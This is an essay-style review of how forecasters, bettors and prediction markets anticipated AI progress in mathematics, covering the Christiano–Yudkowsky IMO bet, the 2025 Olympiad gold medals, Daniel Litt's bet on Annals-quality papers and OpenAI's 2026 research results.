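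The same tools can settle doubts about older proofs. In 2013 Harald Helfgott claimed a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes, and after corrections it ran to more than 500 pages. Quanta Magazine reports that a formal version passed the checker in November 2026. That month the company Axiom Math announced a formalization of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof covers tens of thousands of pages, and said the work had uncovered 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. Johan Commelin, who teased the Grand Challenge's organisers about trust in 2019 and now directs the Mathlib Initiative, called Axiom's work impressive.

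Some forecasts require only that the final answer be a formal proof. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* defines such an AI as one that can formally prove or disprove a statement within roughly a couple of hours, whenever a human mathematician could have found an informal proof or disproof in about ten years. A system could meet that definition by reasoning in prose and translating the result at the end. The Grand Challenge's rules, by contrast, required both the problem and the proof to be in Lean, and left the translation to people.

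The second defence is that formal proof may have helped during training, where outsiders couldn't see it. A lab could have its general-purpose model write Lean proofs, reward the ones that pass, and get a model that also reasons better in prose. Epoch AI thought it plausible that Google had trained the model behind its 2025 IMO gold partly on data from AlphaProof. Labs could also use Lean while searching for a solution. Joseph Myers (2025) posted Lean versions of the 2025 IMO problems in *IMO 2025 problem statements* and asked everyone who reported formal results to use a common version, but exempted systems that used Lean only internally on the way to a prose answer.

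If formal rewards made a large difference, the forecasters of 2020 were right about training and wrong only about what the finished system would look like. Outsiders can't tell whether they did, because the labs disclose so little. Google DeepMind has been most open about its specialised system, AlphaProof. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes its method, and appeared in *Nature* about fifteen months after the silver medal. For the Gemini model that won gold, the company said only that new reinforcement-learning techniques had let it draw on more theorem-proving data, without saying whether those proofs were formal. OpenAI published the prompts for ten of its October results, along with compressed summaries of the model's attempts at them. Those might show whether the model used Lean while it worked, but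 not what it was trained on.

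## The Mathematical Olympiad gold medal

Many people gave a probability that an AI would win gold at the IMO, and a few also discussed what sort of program might do it. The fullest record of both comes from a bet between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who study the risks of advanced AI and disagreed about how suddenly it would arrive. They argued about the IMO in November 2021, and Christiano published the terms of the bet in February 2022.

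### The terms of the bet

Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold level at one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. The AI had to exist before the contest and follow the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge, a 2019 competition that required proofs in Lean. Yudkowsky rejected the Challenge's requirement that developers release the program as open source beforehand, because a lab could have the capability and keep it private. He would have lost the bet under that rule, because neither of the two language models that reached gold in 2025 was public at the time.

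Christiano had started out much more sceptical, and early in the November discussion he put the Grand Challenge significantly more than five years away. He came to think an earlier success more likely after looking up old problems and medal thresholds. In some years a contestant needs only four of the six problems for gold, and some exams suit a machine, so an AI would have four chances at an exam that suited it.

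He thought an AI was less likely to solve the hardest problem on any of the four papers, and gave that a 4% chance. To prevent arguments, he defined the hardest problem in advance as problem 6, or as problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry or if problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement) and problem 6 was algebra.

In 2024 AlphaProof solved problem 6, but Christiano's rule counted problem 3 as the hardest that year because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. AlphaProof failed on problem 3. In 2025 problem 6 counted as the hardest, and no AI solved it. Christiano was therefore right about the hardest problem in both years, but he won nothing for it because Yudkowsky hadn't bet on that question.

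### The kind of program they expected

Christiano wrote his post in response to OpenAI's announcement of its work on formal Olympiad problems, in which Polu and colleagues trained a model to write Lean proofs. In the November discussion he had said he planned to forecast by drawing roughly straight lines through results like those of GPT-f, OpenAI's earlier formal prover. He thought labs had spent so little on theorem proving that they could still increase the computing power by several orders of magnitude. In both remarks he assumed a program built for formal proof.

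The bet didn't test that assumption. Christiano wrote that he and Yudkowsky were "optimistic about similar methods for theorem proving", so a win for either would reveal little about which methods work. He also wrote that it would reveal little about extrapolating trends, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate. He described his 8% as mostly an intuition about a field he had never worked in.

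The readers who commented on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* were more specific about methods. Most of their discussion concerned problems that are hard for people but easy for a dedicated program:

- **Inequalities.** To show that x² + y² + z² − xy − yz − zx is never negative, it is enough to rewrite it as half of (x − y)² + (y − z)² + (z − x)², since squares are never negative. A program can search for such a rewriting automatically. One commenter pointed out that problem 3 from 2005 has a one-line proof of this type.
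- **Geometry.** A program can give every point coordinates, turn the problem into polynomial equations and solve those. Contestants rarely have time for this.
- **Equations in whole numbers, and problems about an unknown function.** Many of these also give way to systematic calculation.

A commenter had recently served on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a contest considered harder than the IMO. He wrote that such problems keep appearing because the people who choose IMO problems don't mind if a calculation could solve one, as long as the calculation would take a good contestant more than a few hours. He pointed out that the 2015 paper had two geometry problems open to calculation, an easy combinatorics problem, an equation in whole numbers and a problem about an unknown function. A dedicated system might score 35 on that paper, he wrote, and still be nowhere near able to solve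 the sixth problem, a harder one in combinatorics.

In 2025 an AI scored exactly 35 by solving five problems and failing the sixth, a combinatorics problem. The commenter had correctly described this result three years earlier, but he expected it to come from a set of specialised solvers, helped on the easy combinatorics by something like AlphaCode, DeepMind's program for writing competition code. He thought a general problem-solver would be about as likely to solve the hardest problem as to win gold. The general-purpose models of 2025 won gold without solving the hardest problem.

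### Scoring the bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed to keep score in bits. The difference between two forecasters' scores is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome. A one-bit lead means that one forecaster gave it twice the probability that the other did.

> Gold by 2025: log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky
>
> No gold by 2025: log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano

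A money bet gives the same result. Suppose each man starts with 1,000 points and they bet at a price of 12%, halfway between their forecasts. Under the Kelly rule, a standard formula for sizing bets, Christiano stakes 333 points and Yudkowsky 45. If AI wins a gold medal, Yudkowsky ends up with 1,333 points and Christiano with 667, a ratio of two to one. If it doesn't, Christiano ends up with 1,045 and Yudkowsky with 955.

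The payoffs are lopsided because both men thought gold unlikely. Yudkowsky won the bet, but he had said only that the chance of gold was at least 16%, which left up to an 84% chance of no gold. Beforehand, each man could expect to gain only 0.04 or 0.05 bits if his own probability was right, so gaining one bit would take 20 or more such bets on average.

Christiano had suggested that anyone who trusted him and Yudkowsky equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. A commenter called this far too strong, given how little effort either had put into the question, and proposed a shift of about 5%. Christiano largely agreed and moved the suggestion to a footnote. He wrote that the bet compared a few hours' thought by each man, and that people already had other evidence about both.

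Yudkowsky could have won more by committing to a higher probability. Christiano pointed this out beforehand and invited him to revise. One commenter gave 30%, based on an intuition that the problem would be easier than most people thought. If Yudkowsky had said 30%, he would have gained 1.9 bits if AI won the medal and lost 0.39 bits if it didn't.

Christiano also said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, from 25% to perhaps 40%. It would raise his probability of a very rapid takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends more on engineering effort than on a slow, smooth increase in scale. Few forecasters state such updates in advance, and his show how much the gold medal surprised him.

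### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which produced the 2.3% and 8.6% forecasts, had 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) counted 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, but its *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. The groups were so close in size that the discrepancy does not affect the results.

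Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, eight months after Christiano's post and four months after Google's Minerva scored 50.3% on MATH. The superforecasters therefore had better evidence than Christiano, but they gave a much lower probability than his 8%. Their forecast covered one fewer contest because the 2022 IMO was already over, but that explains only a small part of the gap. They scored 2.8 bits worse than Yudkowsky, who gave 16%.

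The tournament asked about three other AI benchmarks whose outcomes are known. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's published figures.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test on long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
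| IMO gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were furthest off on the IMO, the only one of the four tests that requires written proofs. They had already seen language models make large gains on the other three tests or on similar ones. To expect similar gains on proofs, they had to believe that the same kind of model would learn to write them.

Superforecasters also expected slow progress in AI generally, so their 2.3% may not reflect a view about mathematics in particular. They gave a 50% chance of "advanced AI" by 2060. The tournament defined this as a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a difficult video game. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, while specialists gave 9%.

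The way the institute collected forecasts may also have affected the 2.3% figure. The IMO question was about the year of the first gold. On other questions about quantities in the tournament, the institute asked each person for the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of their forecast. If it did the same for the IMO question, 2.3% is below the lowest percentile people gave and depends partly on how the institute filled in the tail. Most participants probably never considered whether the chance by 2025 was 2% or 6%.

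Forecasters were usually right to give low probabilities on the tournament's questions. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that continues the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen. Low probabilities were a bad default for AI benchmarks, where change was the norm.

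### Manifold and Metaculus

A reader of Christiano's post opened a market on the bet at Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. Early on, the price put the crowd's probability at 58%. One commenter bet it down to 40% and thought that was still a good price for Christiano's side. But the commenter complained that the stake would be locked up until 2025, when it could have earned more on questions that resolved sooner. Prices on distant events are therefore weak evidence of what bettors believe, and this one was probably too high at the start by the standards of 2022.

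By 2025 the price of the bet's market was more informative, because traders could expect a quick result. According to a commenter, it fell that year from around 85% to about 40% on the eve of OpenAI's announcement. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* stood at 45% at one point, and its *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, which covered only the 2025 contest, stood at 52%. Traders had reasons for doubt. AlphaProof had come within a point of gold in 2024, but Google had published almost nothing about it since, and public language models had done badly on proofs in the spring. After the announcement, the bet's market jumped to 93%, and it resolved as a yes when Christiano confirmed the result.

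Neither market required a particular route. The rules for the 2025 market allowed formal or informal proofs, and a Manifold user reported that Christiano had ruled that formal proofs also counted for the bet. When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, at least one trader remarked under the bet's market that a model apparently no longer needed special mathematical training to solve competition problems.

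Metaculus asked for a date instead. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) opened in March 2021 and drew 284 forecasters. At one stage their median was April 2026, with a 25% chance before February 2025 and a 25% chance after March 2028. A tally that circulated on X after the result, and that seems to follow this question, shows how the median moved:

| Date of forecast | Median predicted year of gold |
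|---|---|
| July 2021 | 2043 |
| July 2022 | 2029 |
| July 2023 | 2028 |
| July 2024 | 2026 |

The median forecast moved 14 years closer between July 2021 and July 2022, a period that ended with Minerva's jump in score on the MATH benchmark. It moved closer again in each of the next two years. Repeated revisions in one direction are a bad sign, because forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it now. Without relevant news, a forecast date should normally move later as the years pass. But there were only three revisions, and all of them may reflect one mistaken belief about how fast language models would improve.

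The wording also matters for judging the forecast, because the 2025 winners from OpenAI and Google were not open source and so did not meet the question's condition. Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad*, which covered only large language models, had a median of 21 November 2025 from 15 forecasters. Metaculus' page for *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) lists related forecasts, in which the median for a public language model was 10 January 2026, five months earlier than the median for an open-source AI of any kind. So a handful of people who considered language models directly expected them to reach gold at about the time they did. Their forecasts came well after those of 2022, but they show that people who considered this route could foresee it before the contest.

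### Expectations in the weeks before

Greg Burnham, who wrote Epoch AI's forecasts for the IMO, based his estimate of a 60% chance that a language model would solve three problems on results from the 2025 USAMO, an American contest with the same format. The best public language models could solve only problems 1 and 4, the two easiest, while an unreleased version of Google's Gemini had also solved problem 2. These results suggested that a model would solve three or four IMO problems if the medium ones were of the right type, but only two if they required creativity.

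Epoch AI also warned that the medal would be a poor measure of AI ability. Contestants' results set the threshold, since about the top 8% get gold, and different problems are hard for people and for machines. A machine would win gold without any new ability if the exam were full of problems that suited it.

Burnham gave a 5% chance that a language model would solve problem 3 or problem 6 or show real creativity, and two models solved problem 3. His forecast was better than this result suggests, because problem 3 was unusually easy that year. More than 15% of the contestants solved it, the highest share for any problem 3 in a decade. Burnham's reasoning failed on proofs instead. He said afterwards on X that language models had improved at them sooner than he had expected.

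The IMO's organisers seem to have had formal proof in mind too. About two months beforehand, they emailed OpenAI about taking part in a Lean version of the contest for AI. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company declined because it was working on reasoning in natural language. He said nobody asked OpenAI about a natural-language version.

### What happened in July 2025

The contest took place on 15 and 16 July on Australia's Sunshine Coast. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, and Google DeepMind followed on 21 July. Both companies' models solved problems 1 to 5 but failed on problem 6, scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold.

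According to Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, the model read the official problem statements, had two sessions of four and a half hours, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without tools or internet access. Three former IMO medallists graded each proof independently and then agreed on a score. The model submitted nothing for problem 6, and Wei said it had recognised that it had no correct solution. He considered this an early sign that the research was on the right track.

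In 2021 Steinhardt, Wei's PhD supervisor, asked him to predict the state of AI mathematics in July 2025. Wei predicted a score of 30% on the MATH benchmark and thought everyone else was too optimistic. The crowd in the forecasting contest had predicted 52%.

Google's model worked under the same time limits and also wrote in ordinary language, without the hand translation or extra days the company had needed the year before. The IMO's own coordinators graded its solutions, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score and called most of the proofs easy to follow.

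Brown wrote that the result was brand new, relied on recently developed techniques, and surprised many of OpenAI's researchers. He said Wei had pursued a research idea that few people believed in. Some people inside the company therefore misjudged the route, as well as outsiders who lacked information.

### How general the two models were

Both companies called their models general-purpose. This claim matters because a language model trained only for the IMO would be closer to the specialised solvers that people discussed in 2022.

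OpenAI made the stronger claim. Jerry Tworek, another of its researchers, wrote that the team did very little work specific to the IMO and just kept training general models. Wei credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation while the model answers. Brown said that the new model thinks for hours, whereas o1 thinks for seconds. He also said that the team had collected, curated and trained on high-quality mathematical data in the preceding months. So the model was general-purpose, and its training gave mathematics special attention, though perhaps no more than programming gets.

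The important technical question is how OpenAI scored prose proofs during reinforcement learning, since there was no stored answer to compare them with. Wei said the work went beyond "clear-cut, verifiable rewards", and Brown mentioned new techniques for tasks that are hard to verify, but neither explained how the scoring worked.

OpenAI's solutions used clipped phrases such as "So cannot. So indeed:", and some readers found them impenetrable. Reasoning models often write their private working this way. The style suggests that OpenAI rewarded the logic of the proofs and hadn't trained the model to present them well, which fits an experimental model that the company had no immediate plan to release.

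Google gave more detail about its preparation. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes a mode of the Gemini model that explores many possible solutions in parallel and combines them. Google trained this version with new reinforcement learning on theorem-proving data, gave it a collection of high-quality solutions to mathematical problems, and added general hints on how to approach IMO problems to its instructions. Contestants prepare in much the same way, so this help hardly makes the result unfair. But "general-purpose" describes the underlying Gemini model better than it does the version that took the exam.

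Evidence from outside the labs supports the claim about generality. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, claimed a full gold performance from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public. The professor said this took no additional training, only scaffolding, a program that prompts a model through several steps instead of asking once. Epoch AI adds that nobody had independently verified the result. MathArena, a project that tests models on fresh competition problems, got a weaker result with a simpler set-up. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one of the medium problems and got substantial partial credit on two others. For each attempt, the model wrote 32 drafts and judged them in a knockout tournament, and MathArena picked the best of several attempts. A general, public model was thus already close to gold before the contest,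 given enough computation.

A commenter on OpenAI's announcement doubted that the method would carry over to other subjects. The commenter argued that proofs are not really hard to verify, since one could in principle translate them into a formal language and run a checker. Training might have succeeded by exploiting this hidden regularity, which legal arguments and business plans lack. The objection is reasonable for other subjects, but it doesn't support the view that language models couldn't learn to write proofs.

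The mathematician Terence Tao raised a different concern, about comparing machines with students. He listed changes to an Olympiad that would raise scores, such as giving contestants days instead of hours, letting a team share partial results, or submitting only the best of several solutions. A system that runs many lines of thought in parallel for four and a half hours gets some of these advantages even though it keeps to the time limit. This matters for judging whether the models were as good as a gold medallist in a fair contest, but not for the bet, because the Grand Challenge's rules set no limit on computing power.

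### The formal system that also solved five

Harmonic, a company that builds AI for mathematics, also entered a system in 2025. Like AlphaProof, its model writes formal proofs, and Epoch AI records that it solved the same five problems. Google released no AlphaProof result for 2025, so nobody can directly score Epoch AI's forecast that AlphaProof had a 70% chance of gold. But Burnham had said his reasoning applied broadly to any system built to produce formal proofs, and Harmonic's result matches what he described.

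Forecasters who expected a dedicated formal prover to reach gold around 2025 were right about that, but they wrongly thought general-purpose language models were much further behind. If Harmonic's system kept to the time limits, Yudkowsky would have won his bet even without the language models. Christiano's 8% and the superforecasters' 2.3% were too low for either route. A forecaster who considered both routes would have given a higher probability than one who considered either alone.

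### Five manageable problems and one very hard one

Epoch AI argued that the medals revealed little about what AI could do. It relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American IMO team. On his scale, the easiest problem of 2025 rates 5 and the hardest 50, a level he calls "brutal".

| Problem | Subject | Rating | How the language models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics with some geometry | 5 | Solved, with much more algebra than necessary |
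| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved by long calculation |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved in the same way as most people |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved in the same way as most people |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved in the same way as most people |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Not solved |

An IMO normally has two hard problems, but the 2025 paper had only one. Only one other paper since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower, and only two other problems in that time were as hard as problem 6. A Gemini model had already solved a problem rated 30 in May, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. The 2025 paper therefore showed that the new models' ability was between 25 and 50, which Epoch AI thought everybody already knew.

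Problem 3 shows what a rating of 25 means. It concerns a function f that turns positive whole numbers into positive whole numbers, with the property that, for all a and b,

> f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a).

The problem asks for the smallest constant c such that f(n) is never more than c × n. The natural approach is to substitute particular values. Setting a = b = n in the condition shows that f(n) divides nⁿ. Trying prime numbers then shows that either f(n) = n for every n, or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p. In the second case, suppose that some odd prime r divides f(n). Setting a = n and b = r shows that f(n), and therefore r, divides rⁿ − 1, which is impossible because r divides rⁿ. So every value of f is a power of 2. A little more work shows that f(n) is at most 4n, and an example reaches that limit, so c = 4. Both language models took this approach, with minor variations.

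Problem 1, the easiest, gave the models more trouble. In it, n straight lines cover a triangle of dots with n dots along each side, and the task is to find how many of the lines can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side. The triangle's boundary contains 3n − 3 dots. A line that doesn't run along a side meets the boundary in at most two dots, so n such lines cover at most 2n. When n is 4 or more, that is too few, so one of the lines must run along a side. Removing that line and its dots leaves a smaller triangle with one line fewer and the same number of sunny lines. Repeating this reduces the problem to n = 3, which one can check by hand.

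Chen's solution covers the reduction in one sentence, because a person can see that removing a side leaves a similar triangle. The models proved the reduction in paragraphs of algebra, which Epoch AI attributes to their lack of spatial intuition. No public model that MathArena tested solved the problem.

Problem 6 asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. Leaving a diagonal uncovered and laying one strip on each side of it in every row takes 4,048 tiles, but the minimum is 2,112. No AI system found that minimum, let alone proved it.

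Christiano had worried in 2022 about this sort of paper, one with many problems that suit a machine. But an easy paper also raises the score needed for gold, because more students do well. The threshold was 29 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025, so a model that solved only the five easier problems needed full marks on all of them. Both language models wrote five proofs without a logical gap and had only one submission for each. Even Epoch AI counted this as a real accomplishment, since it showed that a language model could reliably meet the standard of proof without a program checking its work.

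People also disagreed about whether the proofs were creative. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called them "genuinely creative proofs for hard, novel math problems" and compared the result to a moon landing. Epoch AI found that all five problems could be solved by taking the obvious approach. The worked example above supports Epoch AI's view, at least for problem 3. Measuring creativity would have required a problem rated about 40, and the 2025 exam didn't have one.

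Epoch AI was right about the difficulty of the problems, but the medals were much more informative about the route by which AI reached strong mathematics. In early July, a forecaster could still have believed that language models would remain poor at proofs because nobody could properly reward them for proofs written in prose. By the end of the month, that belief was hard to defend regardless of the problems' difficulty ratings, though it remained unclear how far the method would go.

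People who knew the field had very different views on whether machines that could solve IMO problems would help with research. Kevin Buzzard, the advocate of Lean, doubted it. He recalled arriving at Cambridge as a student with an IMO gold medal, unable to help any of the research mathematicians there. Sheryl Hsu, who worked on OpenAI's result, wrote that she wouldn't be surprised if models were deriving new theorems by the following year. In July 2026 Buzzard was discussing a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that a mathematician had found with Claude.

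## The bet on research papers of top-journal quality

In March 2025, four months before the Olympiad gold, Daniel Litt mocked grand predictions about AI in a thread on X. Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, proposed a bet in reply. If an AI could write number theory papers on its own by 2030 as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top mathematics journal, Litt would pay $750. If not, Besiroglu would pay $250. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that Litt conceded in early August 2026, less than 18 months into the five-year bet.

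### The terms

Let p be the probability that AI succeeds by the deadline. Litt wins $250 with probability 1 − p and loses $750 with probability p, so on average he gains

> 250(1 − p) − 750p = 250 − 1,000p dollars.

This is zero when p is 25%, so the bet made sense for Litt only if he thought AI had less than a 25% chance, and for Besiroglu only if he thought it had more. The odds alone don't show how far either estimate was from 25%, but Litt later described 25% as his own estimate.

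Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, set out the terms for a market on Manifold. The AI gets no detailed mathematical guidance and may use up to $100,000 of computing per paper, a rough estimate of what it costs to have a top mathematician produce one. It must do new research, and Litt judges the quality. It must also be able to do this repeatedly, a condition Litt told Epoch AI was there to rule out a model that "just finds one weird example" refuting a major conjecture, though a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be enough by itself. Litt wrote that he would lean towards Besiroglu if the outcome was unclear.

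The bet's terms did not specify how AI had to produce the papers, but some traders had a route in mind. One put the chance below 10% because a model would have to write 25 or more pages of unusual argument without a mistake, and thought this would require a completely different approach, perhaps full integration with Lean. Another thought AI might find a construction that people considered impossible, then write a paper on its consequences. This trader imagined finding the construction in the style of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to improve programs step by step.

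A third trader argued from cost. The *Annals* publishes around 40 papers a year, so at $100,000 each an AI could match a year of the journal for $4 million. For $400 million it could produce a hundred times as much, which the trader guessed was worth more than everything human mathematicians do in a year. If so, the bet was in effect about whether AI would transform research in general, and anyone who thought that was far off would naturally give it a low probability. By April 2026 the market's price was 63%.

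### What Litt thought was missing

Litt publicly explained his side of the bet several times. Willison (2025) quotes his reaction to the Olympiad gold, in which Litt pointed out that contestants spend about an hour and a half on a problem, while good research takes months or years. He listed long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data as likely obstacles, though he acknowledged that the labs might already have overcome some of them.

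He gave more detail in the interview with Epoch AI, which The Algorithmic Bridge (2026) dates to January 2026. He still put his chance of losing the bet at around 25%, perhaps a little higher. He thought the open problems that AI had solved so far were about as hard as an easy or medium IMO problem. When he asked models for ideas on deep open problems, the answers were almost always nonsense. He guessed that the tools available then raised mathematicians' productivity by no more than a percent or two. He also predicted that AI would solve none of the Millennium Prize Problems on its own within ten years, but OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes eight months later.

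His main argument was that no model could do a task that takes a person six months, and he thought good research was that kind of task. He expected models to do good mathematical research at about the time they could handle software projects of that length.

Litt also thought that models couldn't get to know new objects. A mathematician who meets a new kind of space plays with it, works out small cases and slowly develops a feeling for it. He called this making friends with the object. A model can read the paper that defines the space, but Litt thought that learning the subject properly would require training a new model.

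Litt's most interesting argument concerned benchmarks. Suppose a test problem depends on a little-known fact. A person who doesn't know the fact has to guess that something like it is true and then prove it, which takes mathematical ability. A model trained on the whole literature can reproduce the fact from its training. The same question therefore tests reasoning in people but mostly memory in models. Litt concluded that high scores on FrontierMath, which would mark a person as a successful researcher, meant much less for a model.

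He was right that the models were relying on knowledge, but this didn't make them weak at research. Open problems also often depend on facts that someone has already proved. If a model can use knowledge instead of reasoning on a test problem, it can sometimes do the same on an unsolved one.

### The concession

Litt changed his mind within weeks of the interview. In February a group of mathematicians ran First Proof, which set AI systems ten problems from the organisers' own research, each with a proof of five pages or less. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that AI at least partially solved as many as eight of them, which was more than Litt had expected. In an essay about First Proof, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), he says he now expects to lose the bet and that he had misjudged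 "the capabilities of existing models, let alone near-future models".

Most missed forecasts are wrong about how fast something will improve. Litt was also wrong about how good the models already were, although he tested them often and followed the subject closely. Their ability was hard to judge partly because results depended so much on how people used the models and how many attempts they made.

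The second round of First Proof, in the spring, was stricter. The organisers ran all the systems themselves, and 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade the proofs. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that seven of the ten problems got a passing grade across four AI systems.

When Litt conceded in August, nobody had formally met the condition. The *Annals* had accepted no AI paper, and OpenAI did not list number theory among the fields of the ten results it had just announced. Litt told Be Giant that he expected the condition to be met very soon.

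He gave two explanations for his mistake. The simpler one is that progress was faster than he expected. The other is that he had expected models to do mathematics "in a slightly more human way", so that a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. Instead, he saw a system that did excellent work on a small part of what mathematicians do. It still lacked many human skills, but some of them turned out to be unnecessary because it was so far ahead of people in other ways.

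Litt's account of the route also explains why he got the date wrong. He had a list of skills that people use to do good research, and he saw that the models lacked several. If a model needs every skill, the date depends on the last one to arrive, but models can do good research much sooner if their strengths make up for their gaps.

### How a model beat Erdős's grid

The best example of breadth making up for other skills is a result that OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

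A square grid of the right scale can have many pairs of points at distance 1. In a grid with whole-number coordinates, the point (0, 0) has 8 neighbours at distance √5, such as (1, 2) and (2, −1), 16 at √65 and 32 at √1105. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √1105 turns the last distance into 1. The numbers 5, 65 = 5 × 13 and 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17 are products of primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and each new prime doubles the number of neighbours.

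But the primes get bigger, so each doubling needs a much larger grid than the last. The number of neighbours per point grows without limit, but more slowly than any fixed power of n, even n^0.001. Erdős conjectured that no other arrangement could do essentially better.

The model found arrangements in which the number of neighbours does grow like a fixed power of n. It applied Erdős's idea to a different kind of number. A grid point (a, b) can stand for the complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Algebraic number theory studies larger systems, in which each number has f complex coordinates instead of one. A single well-chosen prime splits into one pair of factors in the ordinary grid but into f pairs in a suitable larger system, which gives f doublings, or roughly 2^f neighbours.

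The number of points, n, also grows, but only by about the same factor for each coordinate, so n is roughly C^f for some constant C. If C were 1,000, the number of neighbours would be about n^0.1. Keeping only one complex coordinate of each point puts the points back in the plane. No two points land in the same place, and the chosen distances all remain exactly 1.

This works only if such systems exist with f as large as one likes and C fixed. Number theorists had known how to produce them since the 1960s, but few people who work on point sets in the plane know that part of algebraic number theory, and most of those who tried the problem had been trying to prove Erdős right.

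Litt called it the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself. It also meets a test he suggested in January, which was to judge whether a proof contains a really new idea by waiting to see how many further results people get out of it. By 1 August, ten weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* listed five follow-up papers. In one of them, Thomas Bloom and three other mathematicians show that the sum-product conjecture, which is also well known, is false for real numbers.

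### From ten results to 372

The ten results in that announcement came from an internal version of OpenAI's model Astra. One shows that some groups (the algebraic objects that describe symmetry) are not "sofic", meaning finite permutations can't approximate them well. Mathematicians had looked for such a group for years. Another gives new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space, and a third determines the largest possible volume of a certain kind of convex shape in every dimension. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote Lean proofs.

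OpenAI put the cost of the tokens needed to find all ten solutions at about $2,000. That is $200 each, or one five-hundredth of the bet's limit. But the figure seems to cover only successful attempts, and nobody outside the company knew how many had failed. Understanding AI, a newsletter, guessed that the model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried. It noted that AI had solved only three of the 50 problems in Epoch AI's collection of open problems, and mostly the less interesting ones.

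The release of 6 October gave a better idea of the success rate. Leech and colleagues report that the model tried about 4,000 major open problems and that OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 of them, about 9% of those it tried. By their count, 90 of the problems were on a list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, though an AI made the ranking.

OpenAI said it got almost all of the results by giving a single agent a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing. So the release didn't depend on a large team of agents, as the Navier–Stokes solution had, or on a person steering the conversation.

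Leech and colleagues estimated a cost of $100 to $1,000 per result. If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, OpenAI paid roughly $1,100 to $11,000 per solved problem, because it made about 11 attempts for each one it solved. Even the higher figure is about a ninth of the bet's allowance.

Litt's argument about six-month tasks looks weaker after this. Problems that had occupied people for decades took a model a few hours. The time a person needs for a problem includes learning the background, waiting for someone in another field to prove a useful fact, and noticing that fact. A model trained on the literature across fields can skip much of this. In the interview, Litt described a problem he came across in 2016 but didn't solve until 2024, partly because one ingredient didn't exist until 2023.

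The release also covered number theory, the subject of the bet. One paper concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The zeros that matter lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all have real part 1/2. Before October, nobody could rule out zeros in a strip of fixed width along either edge, however narrow. The model proved that none of these zeros has real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8.

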